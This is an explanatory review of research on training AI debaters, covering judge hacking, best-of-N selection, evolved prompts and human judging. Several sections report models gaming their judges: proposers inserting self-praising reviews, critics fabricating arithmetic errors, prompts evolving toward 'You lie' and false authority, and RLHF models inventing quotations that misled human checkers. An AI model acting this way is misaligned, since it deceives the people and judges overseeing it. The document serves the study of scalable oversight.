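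The judge's MCC started lower in that condition but fell at about the same rate as the standard judge's. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the MCC's level for keeping accuracy stable. The MATS runs showed that a proposer can still learn something from a judge that makes many errors. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge, apparently because a critic alone already kept its verdicts stable.

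The language was considerably worse than one might expect from these results. In AB, the critic mostly bluffed, using capital letters and invented quotations, and almost all of its valid objections were about numbers copied incorrectly. The judge was easily swayed. In ABA, the critic bluffed similarly, and the proposer's rebuttals also became accusatory.

But the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read a rebuttal. The rebuttal may help by identifying false quotations, or its emphatic style may just offset the critic's. Speaking order probably matters too, since the proposer speaks last in ABA but the critic spoke last in the MATS runs.

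One printed debate shows how little a critique and rebuttal can contain. The proposer had correctly solved a problem about two numbers, x and y, that satisfy xʸ = yˣ. The critic identified no error and only asked the judge to examine the calculus carefully. The proposer answered that the critic had misrepresented its argument and called the critique "baseless", but it also usefully restated the relevant calculation. The judge accepted the solution in four short sentences.

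### Models told to deceive

If training can override an instruction to be honest, it might also override one to deceive. The team told the proposer to solve each problem privately, insert one subtle mistake, and present a wrong answer as convincingly as possible.

At first the proposer followed its instructions, though often clumsily. Its solutions contained unexplained leaps, and one included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In a printed example, the proposer showed that its method had found no solution in the cases it tried, then gave 1024 as the answer anyway. The judge identified the gap and rejected the answer.

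Later in training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Peak accuracy was about the same as with the usual prompt, with or without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to persuade the judge than inventing a convincing wrong answer. In condition A, however, the proposer went on to hack the judge, as it did with the usual prompt. With the weakened judge, it did so more slowly than usual, perhaps because it first spent about 20% of the run learning to disregard the instruction.

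A critic instructed to mislead changed in the opposite direction. At first it was vague and pedantic, and it often missed obvious mistakes or conceded to bad mathematics. After training with the weakened judge, it fabricated arithmetic errors and invented flaws, and the judge accepted these claims. Deception increased the critic's reward but not the proposer's, and their language changed accordingly.

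The researchers describe this as a mild test. A model that deceives because a prompt tells it to can stop once deception no longer earns reward, whereas one that had learned to deceive in earlier training might find better ways to do it. Both roles could also cooperate against the judge if the model started out misaligned, and debate gives an accurate reward only if each side is really trying to win.

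### Remedies without an opponent

The team also tried to protect the judge without a critic. In one experiment, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one, but the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than in condition A.

This result complicates the evidence from Arnesen and colleagues' experiments that competition makes speeches more informative even without replies. But their debaters defended different answers and used verified quotations. Two solutions from the same proposer may reach the same answer, and then the judge can choose between them only by how they look, so competition rewards presentation. The result comes from a preliminary experiment without held-out problems, so it is weaker evidence than the main runs.

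In another experiment, the researchers asked for legibility directly. The proposer had to divide its solution into numbered steps, with a character limit on each, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in condition A and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the format took up some of the model's capacity for mathematics. The format also doesn't prevent false steps or empty sentences, since either can be numbered.

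Allowing draws in debates did not help either. The team concludes that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, because a critic that never learned did not help. This conclusion contradicts the unpublished results that the MATS researchers mentioned.

### When the critic knows the answer

A critic might nitpick because it can't tell whether a solution is right. To test this, the researchers trained critics with the correct answers while keeping the proposer fixed. They rewarded one critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well, so the model could recognize good solutions.

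Another critic earned reward when the judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. It improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge stuck too closely to its initial assessment.

The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the slow progress counts against the view that informative arguments naturally win. Critics without a word limit quickly swayed the same judge by producing large amounts of text. If a judge responds more readily to length than to accurate advice, debate training will favor length unless the rules forbid it.

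### Why hacking spreads more easily than mathematics

The two skills generalized differently when the team repeated the experiment with a random fifth of the training problems. When the reward came from correct answers, the proposer did better on the problems it had seen but worse on the held-out ones, as one would expect after training on too few examples.

The gap between seen and unseen problems widened much less when the reward came from the judge, and the full-sized runs showed the same difference. The proposer apparently learned ways of earning reward that worked on almost any problem. For example, the comment that Bob can't find flaws fits a problem about logarithms as well as one about letters, whereas the method for counting typing orders helps with few other problems.

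The evidence is indirect, because the judge's reward also includes credit for correct mathematics, and the researchers say they don't fully understand the gap. But if they are right, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach the model a habit that it uses everywhere. Removing some of those problems from training might not remove the habit.

### How far the results reach

The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer with a critic, but it might not stay stable indefinitely. The team reported training time only as percentages of each run, so outsiders can't tell how many updates the critic's effect lasted or compare the runs with longer ones at AI companies.

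The contrast with the MATS results may depend on how much the models had left to learn. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that the MATS model could already solve most of its easier problems and recognize correct solutions before training began. Such a model can gain little more reward by improving its mathematics, so persuasion may become the easier way to win. On harder problems, the proposer could keep earning reward by becoming more accurate, at least until its accuracy leveled off. The researchers don't know why it stayed below the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

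The judge ruled only on the final answer, so precise criticism was less decisive than it would be in a debate about reasoning. Even if the critic found a real flaw in one step, the answer might still be right, and the judge would have to solve the problem independently to know. An exact objection to a step could therefore leave the judge almost as uncertain as a vague attack on the answer.

In mathematics, the judge can at least do calculations to help check an argument. The team warns that on questions of value or taste, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds plausible. The judge and debaters were also similar models trained on similar data, so the gap in ability between them may not resemble the gap between people and a far more capable system.

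The researchers' analysis of the transcripts was partly automated, and they do not claim to know every trick that the critic prevented. They did not ask people to read the solutions or judge the debates. They have strong evidence that a critic removed one conspicuous kind of drift, but a solution without imaginary reviewers can still be hard for a person to follow.

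## Does selecting the best of many samples distort language less than training?

Best-of-N selection optimizes a debater more mildly than the reinforcement learning in Google DeepMind's runs, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers also use it to predict the effects of training. If picking the best of ten speeches fools a judge, training would probably fool it too. Selection keeps rare phrasings rare, but it can make a habit the model already has appear in nearly every speech.

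### What selection can change

Suppose a model has written a pool of N outputs, and a judge has ranked them from 1 (worst) to N (best). Best-of-n selection draws n of them at random, putting each back before the next draw, and keeps the one with the highest rank. The probability of keeping the output with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank r or lower. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. Subtracting it leaves the cases in which r is the best output drawn. With a pool of four and two draws, the probabilities are:

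| Rank | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 1/16 − 0 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 4/16 − 1/16 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 9/16 − 4/16 | 0.3125 |
| 4 (best) | 1 − 9/16 | 0.4375 |

In a single random draw, each output would have a probability of 0.25. Selection makes the best output more likely and the worst less likely, but it adds no new outputs.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the equivalent formula for sampling directly from a model. The formula implies that selection can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. If a phrase appears in a share p of the model's speeches, the chance that at least one of n samples contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Selection can't make the phrase more common than that, even if the judge picks a speech containing it whenever there is one.

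| Share of original speeches with the phrase | Most it can reach with 10 samples | Most it can reach with 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 87.8% |
| 25% | 94.4% | 99.7% |

The limit therefore protects against strange new wording much better than against phrases the model already overuses. If a model begins a quarter of its speeches with "Let us be absolutely clear" and the judge likes the phrase enough, nearly all of the selected speeches could begin that way.

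Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced. Suppose a phrase appears in one speech in a thousand, and each round of training doubles its odds. After ten rounds, it appears in about half of all speeches. Selecting the best of ten samples could raise its frequency to at most one speech in a hundred.

### A distance that does not measure style

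Researchers often describe how far optimization has moved a model by its KL divergence from the original, the same quantity that a KL penalty limits. For best-of-n selection, the usual formula is

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence from the original model is about 1.40 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for 10 samples and 2.05 for 20. A divergence of 1.40 means a selected speech is typically about four times as probable under selection as under the original model, since e^1.40 is about 4.

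Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the judge prefers one of them. Selection can at most make the preferred output certain, which is a divergence of ln 2 (about 0.69), but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. For long speeches, which a model almost never repeats word for word, the formula is close to the true value.

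Even from an exact KL divergence, we could infer little about style. If the model that begins a quarter of its speeches with "Let us be absolutely clear" were changed only so that it began every speech that way, the divergence would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats, almost exactly the bound for 10 samples. A model changed to choose more relevant quotations could have the same divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the general point that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially while raising the KL only slightly, and that other changes raise the KL without affecting the reward at all.

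Win rate is no better as a measure here. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n samples beats a single ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 91% for ten samples. A judge that scored speeches by how often they contained the letter "e" could produce nearly the same win rate if it used that rule both to select speeches and to compare them.

### Selecting too hard

Selection can make outputs worse as well as better. Gao and colleagues showed this by letting a large reward model, which scores text, stand in for human opinion. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The stand-in's score for the selected outputs rose at first and later fell, following

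gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α measures how quickly selection helps at first, and β measures how quickly the imitation's errors take over. The gain is largest when d is α/(2β). Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 samples, and then checked it with 60,000.

Quality rose and then fell with both methods, but reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, as measured by KL divergence, over the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues explain that selection searches close to the original model, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving away from it. When they compared the methods by how much each had raised the smaller reward model's score, the results were much more similar, though quality peaked higher with reinforcement learning. Selection may therefore distort outputs less mainly because it stops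 sooner. These experiments are only indirect evidence about wording in debates, because they used general instructions and measured overall quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the useful amount of optimization depends on what the scoring model has learned. They proved that, if the true quality of responses follows a bell curve, the average gain cannot exceed

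σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in true quality, K is the KL budget, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the scoring model, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of comparisons, the bound is 1.67σ for the best of 10 samples and 2.02σ for the best of 20. With too few comparisons, the second term is smaller, and a larger KL budget cannot raise the bound. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the results closely matched the predicted dependence on M for both best-of-N and another way of reweighting outputs.

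A debate judge is often a general-purpose model that was never trained on such comparisons, so the formula does not apply to it directly, though the reasoning probably does. A judge has limited information about which speeches are good. Once selection has made full use of that information, drawing more samples favors whatever else the judge happens to reward.

### Letting the debater choose

Either the debating model or the judge can select the best sample. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro 1.5 write four versions of each argument and choose the most persuasive. They tested debates on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic, with the same model or a weaker one as judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used the judge's preferences to choose among up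 to 16 samples.

Choosing from four versions seemed to raise the debater's Elo rating, a measure of skill calculated from wins and losses. But it did not substantially raise judge accuracy, so the debater had apparently become more persuasive without telling the judge anything more useful. Kenton and colleagues call the accuracy result "a mildly negative sign" for debate training, because best-of-N is meant to approximate that training.

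This test put little pressure on the debater's language, though. The bound for four samples is only 0.64 nats, and a debater that selects by its own preferences cannot find phrases that work only on another judge. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the judge for the main Elo ratings, so part of the rise may come from the same model selecting arguments and then judging them. Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts and found the arguments cogent and well structured. That is some evidence that mild selection leaves language readable, but they did not compare the wording of selected and unselected arguments.

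### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used much stronger selection to predict what debate training would do. Its main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, proofs in the Lean proof-checking language, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The team chose questions that Sonnet solved sometimes, but in no more than 60% of attempts, so that selection could still improve the results.

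For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and its probability of "yes" became the score. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost about $500.

The selection was nested. The team first worked out which critique a skilled critic would choose, then which solution would do best against it. In the invented example below, each of two solutions has four critiques, and the numbers are the judge's confidence in the solution after reading each critique.

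| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Critique 4 | Average critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.456 |
| Solution B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.513 |

The last column uses the probabilities calculated earlier for a pool of four, but gives the largest, 0.4375, to the critique that hurts the solution most. Solution A beats B when the critic is average, but B wins when the critic picks the better of two attempts, because one critique of A is severely damaging. Whether this change improves accuracy depends on whether that critique found a real mistake.

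Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of selected solutions that were correct. The proposer overfit to the judge even though no weights had changed. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the overfitting on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

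These accuracy figures are weak evidence about rhetoric. On the programming problems, the proposer was told to write a single program with no text after it, so it could only use the comments to persuade. The judge was probably approving programs that looked right but failed on unusual inputs, a kind of judge hacking that can occur without language drift.

Extra text does not fully explain the critic's benefit. Arcadia Alignment gave a lone proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

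### Optimizing the critic made no clear difference

Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques did not detectably improve proposer accuracy over using an ordinary critique, and neither did choosing the best rebuttal. This held for several debaters and judges, and for another 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time.

Optimizing the critic may still help despite this result. Stronger selection uses fewer critiques from each pool, so the estimates become noisier just as any benefit should be growing. The benefit might also appear only after the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary critic, and selecting among 50 solutions may be too weak to get it there. That would help reconcile the result with Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a critic that never learned did not help.

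A follow-up analysis posted with Arcadia Alignment's results compares two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of whether a solution is right, had a large effect. Picking the harshest critique, which challenges the solution more strongly, had almost no effect except on the programming problems when the debate included a rebuttal. If this holds more widely, researchers could get most of the benefit of a critic without rewarding it for sounding harsh.

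The critics in these experiments were harsh anyway, because the prompt told them they were "forbidden from conceding". The condemnations in the MATS runs, by contrast, came from optimization. The team had also turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, so critics often gave the judge reason to distrust them by raising and withdrawing several supposed flaws before they found a real one.

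### When a critique tells the judge something new

One of the printed programming problems shows what selection rewarded. The task is to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a tree with N branches of length M. The proposer guessed a wrong formula that fit the one sample answer it was given.

The judge remained 59% confident in the solution after the weaker critique, which tried several small cases, said the formula matched all of them by accident, and still insisted that it must fail elsewhere. The judge's confidence fell to zero after the stronger critique, which tried two branches of length one, said the correct answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and claimed that this "definitively breaks the formula".

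The correct answer for that case is 5. The walker takes one step to the first endpoint, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other endpoint. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails here, and the case was a useful one, but its arithmetic was wrong. The weaker critique used the same case and miscalculated the answer as 6. Selection favored the critique that claimed a specific failure. The judge evidently didn't catch the arithmetic mistake, and an equally confident miscalculation could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

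Arcadia Alignment found that selecting stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, generally because a stronger critic could produce a counterexample. It hurt on another problem because even the best critic couldn't find one. In one critique of that problem, the critic writes "Concrete failing case" in bold, works through the numbers, concludes that the program gets the case right, and then says that some larger case could fail. A judge that reads only for a general impression might still count this as evidence of a bug.

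*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a critique is informative only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings of models where debate helped, and both failed in the other two. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

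The researchers reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking themselves. In the pairings where debate helped, judges had done so in 91% to 100% of the debates reviewed. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, where debate did not help, the figure was 67% to 82% when the judge heard only the proposer and 16% to 31% when a critic also spoke. The critic seems to have made the gpt-oss judge less careful. Five pairings are too few to generalize from, and the pairings where debate helped also used the more capable models, so general ability could explain part of the difference.

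In the successful pairings, debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the programming tests, adding a second consultant for the proposer's side did not produce the same benefit, so the judge needed an independent check and not just more argument.

This matters for selection because the judge's habits determine which critiques win. Picking the most damaging critique will tend to favor real counterexamples if the judge checks claims, but will favor whichever critique sounds most certain if the judge only summarizes them. The debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* involved neither selection nor training, so they do not show how critics would change under either.

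Rebuttals had almost no effect in those debates, where judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on two of its three tasks. One likely reason is that critics in the first study could agree with a correct solution, while Arcadia's critics had to attack every solution, which gave an honest proposer many more false claims to correct.

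### Habits that selection cannot reveal

Arcadia Alignment warns that its method can't show how behavior learned on one question carries over to others. Reinforcement learning might favor tricks that work on almost any question, which the team calls "universal judge-hacking".

Selecting the best of many samples doesn't change the model's weights, so a phrase that helps a solution win on one question is no more likely to appear on the next. Suppose a stock phrase raises the judge's confidence by one point, while its confidence in ten sampled solutions varies by 20 points for other reasons. The phrase will rarely decide which solution wins. Training, however, makes the model more likely to use the phrase each time it helps, and these changes add up over many questions.

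Selection would therefore rarely reveal some of the worst drift in Google DeepMind's runs, such as the solutions that included their own favorable reviews. If the original model wrote such a review once in 10,000 attempts, selecting the best of 20 samples would produce a solution containing one at most once in 500 times. So the team treats success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for a set of debate rules to work in training.

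### Evolving the instructions

Drift can build up without any change to the weights if the winning text becomes the starting point for the next round. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, selected debaters' prompts this way. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these prompts competed in debates on QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the worse half of each family and had a language model write new prompts inspired by the survivors. They repeated this for 20 generations.

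As a comparison, they generated the same number of prompts without building on earlier winners, which is close to best-of-N applied to strategies. Excluding a family deliberately evolved to perform badly, the evolved prompts averaged an Elo rating of 544, against 412 for the comparison. Repeated selection raised ratings more than a single round did, as one would expect if small advantages accumulate.

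In one run with the smallest model, prompts based on rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The earliest deception prompts included blunt instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". Later ones told the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic, cite its achievements, and emphasize an overwhelming consensus among experts. A speech that followed these later instructions would be fluent and confident but would tell the judge nothing about what happens in the story.

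Most of the prompts also grew longer and harder to read. In a run with the largest model, rationality prompts went from about 10 words to more than 200. But these prompts are instructions to the debaters, who still had to keep each argument to 150 words, so longer prompts don't show that the arguments became harder to follow. The prompts may also have grown just because the model that rewrote them tended to make them elaborate. Reedi and colleagues printed many of the evolved prompts but did not measure the language of the debates.

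Reedi and colleagues also evolved prompts for a different goal, the truth condition, in which two debaters still defended opposite answers but scored as a team when the judge chose correctly. The researchers compared the two goals by the generalization gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used for evolution minus accuracy on new questions. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the smallest and largest question sets and three sizes of Qwen 2.5 model.

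| Questions used | Goal | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Persuasion | −2.3 | 1.5 | −7.1 |
| 3 | Truth | 11.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | Persuasion | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 100 | Truth | 0.2 | −1.9 | 2.8 |

Reedi and colleagues found a smaller gap for persuasion than for truth in 10 of the 12 conditions they tested, and accuracy on new questions was often as high or higher with persuasion. They conclude that competing to persuade teaches more transferable reasoning than cooperating to find the truth.

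Much of the result has a simpler explanation. Evolving prompts for truth uses the correct answers, so it can favor prompts that happen to suit the three questions used. Evolving them for persuasion never uses the answers, so it has less opportunity to inflate accuracy on those questions, whether or not the prompts lead to good reasoning. With 100 questions, the gap between the two methods shrank to about three points or less, and evolving for truth did better with the middle-sized model.

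Higher Elo ratings went with higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run. But that comparison covered every prompt family, including one that told debaters to argue incoherently, and such debaters will both lose debates and leave the judge uninformed. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the best deceptive prompts helped the judge as much as the best rational ones. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

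## Do people understand debaters optimized to win?

Language drift concerns whether people can follow what debaters say, but language models gave nearly all the verdicts on optimized debaters in the experiments described so far. A model judge may learn something from a sentence that means nothing to a person, and only experiments with human judges can show how often this happens.

Most of those experiments record which answer each person chose, which doesn't establish whether the person understood the debate. In the debate about the captain who abandoned her ship, a person might correctly choose the fuel leak after reading the verified quotation about the tank, without understanding the rest of the speech. Someone who understood every sentence could still choose wrongly because the debater never quoted the log. Researchers can also measure how long people take to read a debate and how confident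 they feel afterwards. Comprehension, meaning whether people can explain what each side claimed and why, is the closest measure of clarity, but researchers have measured it least.

### People judging the best of 16 speeches

The most heavily optimized debaters that people have judged come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated QuALITY questions about stories for three rounds, writing simultaneously. For each speech, the program sampled 16 versions, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. This optimizes the debaters much less than long reinforcement learning would.

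The researchers also tried critique-and-refinement, in which one model writes several critiques of a draft, another picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft in response. Choosing the best of several samples worked better, though increasing the number of samples beyond 16 didn't help GPT-4-Turbo further.

Software marked verified quotations for the judge, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments. Debaters had up to 150 words per speech and consultants up to 300, so debates and consultancies both had a 900-word limit. The researchers set strict limits because GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favored longer speeches even when they were worse.

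| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human judges' figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments on 47 questions. The 60% figure for no debate comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over it is only approximate. The 10-point gain over consultancy is more reliable. The researchers chose the 21 judges from 30 recruits because they tended to agree with one another and explained their decisions well, so they were not typical readers.

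### Whether more persuasive debaters helped people

Khan and colleagues are best known for finding that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and rewriting, and gave each debater two Elo ratings. One rating, E_C, covered debates in which it defended the correct answer, and the other, E_I, covered debates in which it defended the wrong one. When a debater meets its own copy, the ratings imply that the judge will be right with probability

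1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the correct side is expected to win 50% of the time. A 50-point lead raises this to 57%, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76%. In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had larger leads. Improving a debater helped it more when it argued for the correct side than when it argued for the wrong one.

Consultants showed the opposite pattern. Selection made them more persuasive mainly when they defended wrong answers, so judge accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that ordinary training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones. Selection could therefore improve arguments for wrong answers more, by finding deceptive arguments that the models rarely produced.

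Both trends come from model judges, and the evidence on people is limited to loose comparisons. People were less accurate when they judged debaters built from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 than when they judged debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, but GPT-4-Turbo is also a more capable model, so the difference may have little to do with selection. In the pilot experiments and the main test, people's accuracy in debates without live questions ranged from 86% to 92%. The first pilot used GPT-4 with no selection. The questions, prompts and length limits changed between experiments, so these figures could hide a moderate benefit or harm from selection. The results show that people could still use speeches chosen from 16 samples, but not that selection made the speeches clearer.

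### Quotations and the prose around them

People may have learned more from the quotations than from the debaters' own words. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges partway through the project, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

The researchers also tested the debaters' own words and quotations separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could use only their own words, more accurate when they could also quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The debaters' prose lowered accuracy because it helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one. The researchers kept the prose anyway because bare quotations are unnatural for people to read.

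An earlier experiment, described in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), came close to running this test on people. The researchers hired ten professional writers to rebut existing arguments about QuALITY stories. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they supported, so they too had a reason to optimize for winning. The judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could look at the story. They always saw quotations supporting each answer, but only sometimes saw the arguments and rebuttals.

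Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only quotations, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals. In the remaining cases they chose wrongly or abstained. A stronger incentive to abstain when unsure lowered these figures to 66.7% and 64.7%. Reading the arguments made no statistically significant difference under either incentive. An earlier paper by the same group, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), had also found no benefit from a single argument for each answer.

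Bad writing does not explain the result. Two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, and scored those defending the correct answer higher. The arguments were readable and competent, but they did not measurably help people who had the quotations and some time with the story. A study that measured only readability would therefore not show whether a debate is informative.

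### Longer debates between people

Michael and colleagues got better results by hiding the story from the judge and letting the judge decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference from earlier experiments. A debater who might always face another round has less to gain from lying, a judge who can question the debaters can ask them to clarify, and a judge who cannot read the story has to rely on what they write. The new design changed all three conditions at once, so it is unclear which one mattered.

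Nobody had trained a model for these debates, but the human debaters were under pressure to win. They competed on leaderboards, learned the correct answer after every debate and discussed their mistakes in regular feedback sessions. When they worked as consultants for wrong answers, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. The judges came from the same group of 19 people, most of whom had debated competitively. Members of the group had months to learn one another's habits, so the judges' accuracy is weak evidence of how well a newcomer would have followed the arguments.

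The study also tested GPT-4 as a debater, with instructions and examples but no selection or debate training. Judges were right 78% of the time in its debates and 80% in its consultancies, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments and gave people 2.5.

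Some pressure to win could make a debater more useful to a reader, because an unoptimized debater may be repetitive and evasive. Khan and colleagues found that selection led debaters to use more verified quotations, which fits this idea, although more quotations do not guarantee a better explanation.

### Changing people's minds about real facts

On most questions that matter, judges start with beliefs, some of them wrong, whereas readers of a new story have no opinions about its characters. Carro and colleagues tested judges who already held beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, their October 2026 study of claims about science and technology.

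Each participant chose between two opposing statements on a general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between two more specific statements, said how confident they were, read a three-round debate, and chose again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had 100 words per turn. Nobody had trained them to debate or selected among their speeches.

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way, raising the share who were correct from 41% to 58%. People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved most, from 20% correct to 44%. In the consultancy group of 80 people, 20% switched to the right answer and 22.5% switched away from it.

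The improvement is statistically significant, but with only 92 people, the final accuracy of 58% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the gain came from undoing false beliefs that had pushed people below chance, which is useful, but people still did not reliably identify the truth.

People did far better in the QuALITY debates, and verified quotations are one likely reason. In a printed debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one debater correctly argues that a ban in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and mentions Concorde. The other insists that supersonic passenger aircraft never worked reliably and adds, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Both speeches are easy to read, but a person who has never heard of Concorde can't tell which debater is right, because no software checks their claims and the experiment did not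 allow participants to look anything up.

### Reinforcement learning without an opponent

The best evidence on how people respond to heavily optimized language comes from a study that did not use debates. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train small models (about 7 billion parameters) to answer QuALITY questions and write programs. The question-answering model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. It had first learned to imitate arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiment.

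In one version, the reward came from a model that predicted the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' human judges on arguments. A second version used a model of general preferences, trained on the choices of visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots. There was no large set of human verdicts for programming, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the task. This imitated how people checked programs in a pilot, where they mostly wrote a few simple tests.

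The researchers then asked people to check outputs from before and after training. For story questions, 35 people experienced in reading and writing had three minutes per question and could see the story. For programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The false acceptance rates below show how often people approved wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Human error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
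|---|---|---|
| Stories, predicted verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their work more often. In the first version, people made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

After training, the misleading arguments were in some ways better written, and they would probably have scored higher on a test of fluency. Before training, a wrong argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which gave it away. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and their fallacies were subtler. Its invented evidence was also more convincing. In one example, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the person checking the argument cited those statistics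 as a reason to agree.

The programs became harder to read after training. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people could not easily find the error by reading the code and ran tests instead. The wrong programs often passed every test people wrote.

These results fit the claim that a model trained to persuade without an opponent learns to mislead people. But the people also had no software to mark the invented quotations as false, as they would have had in the QuALITY debates, and only three minutes to search a long story. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the model improved and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the reward mattered too, and reinforcement learning by itself was not the cause.

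### Models as stand-ins for people

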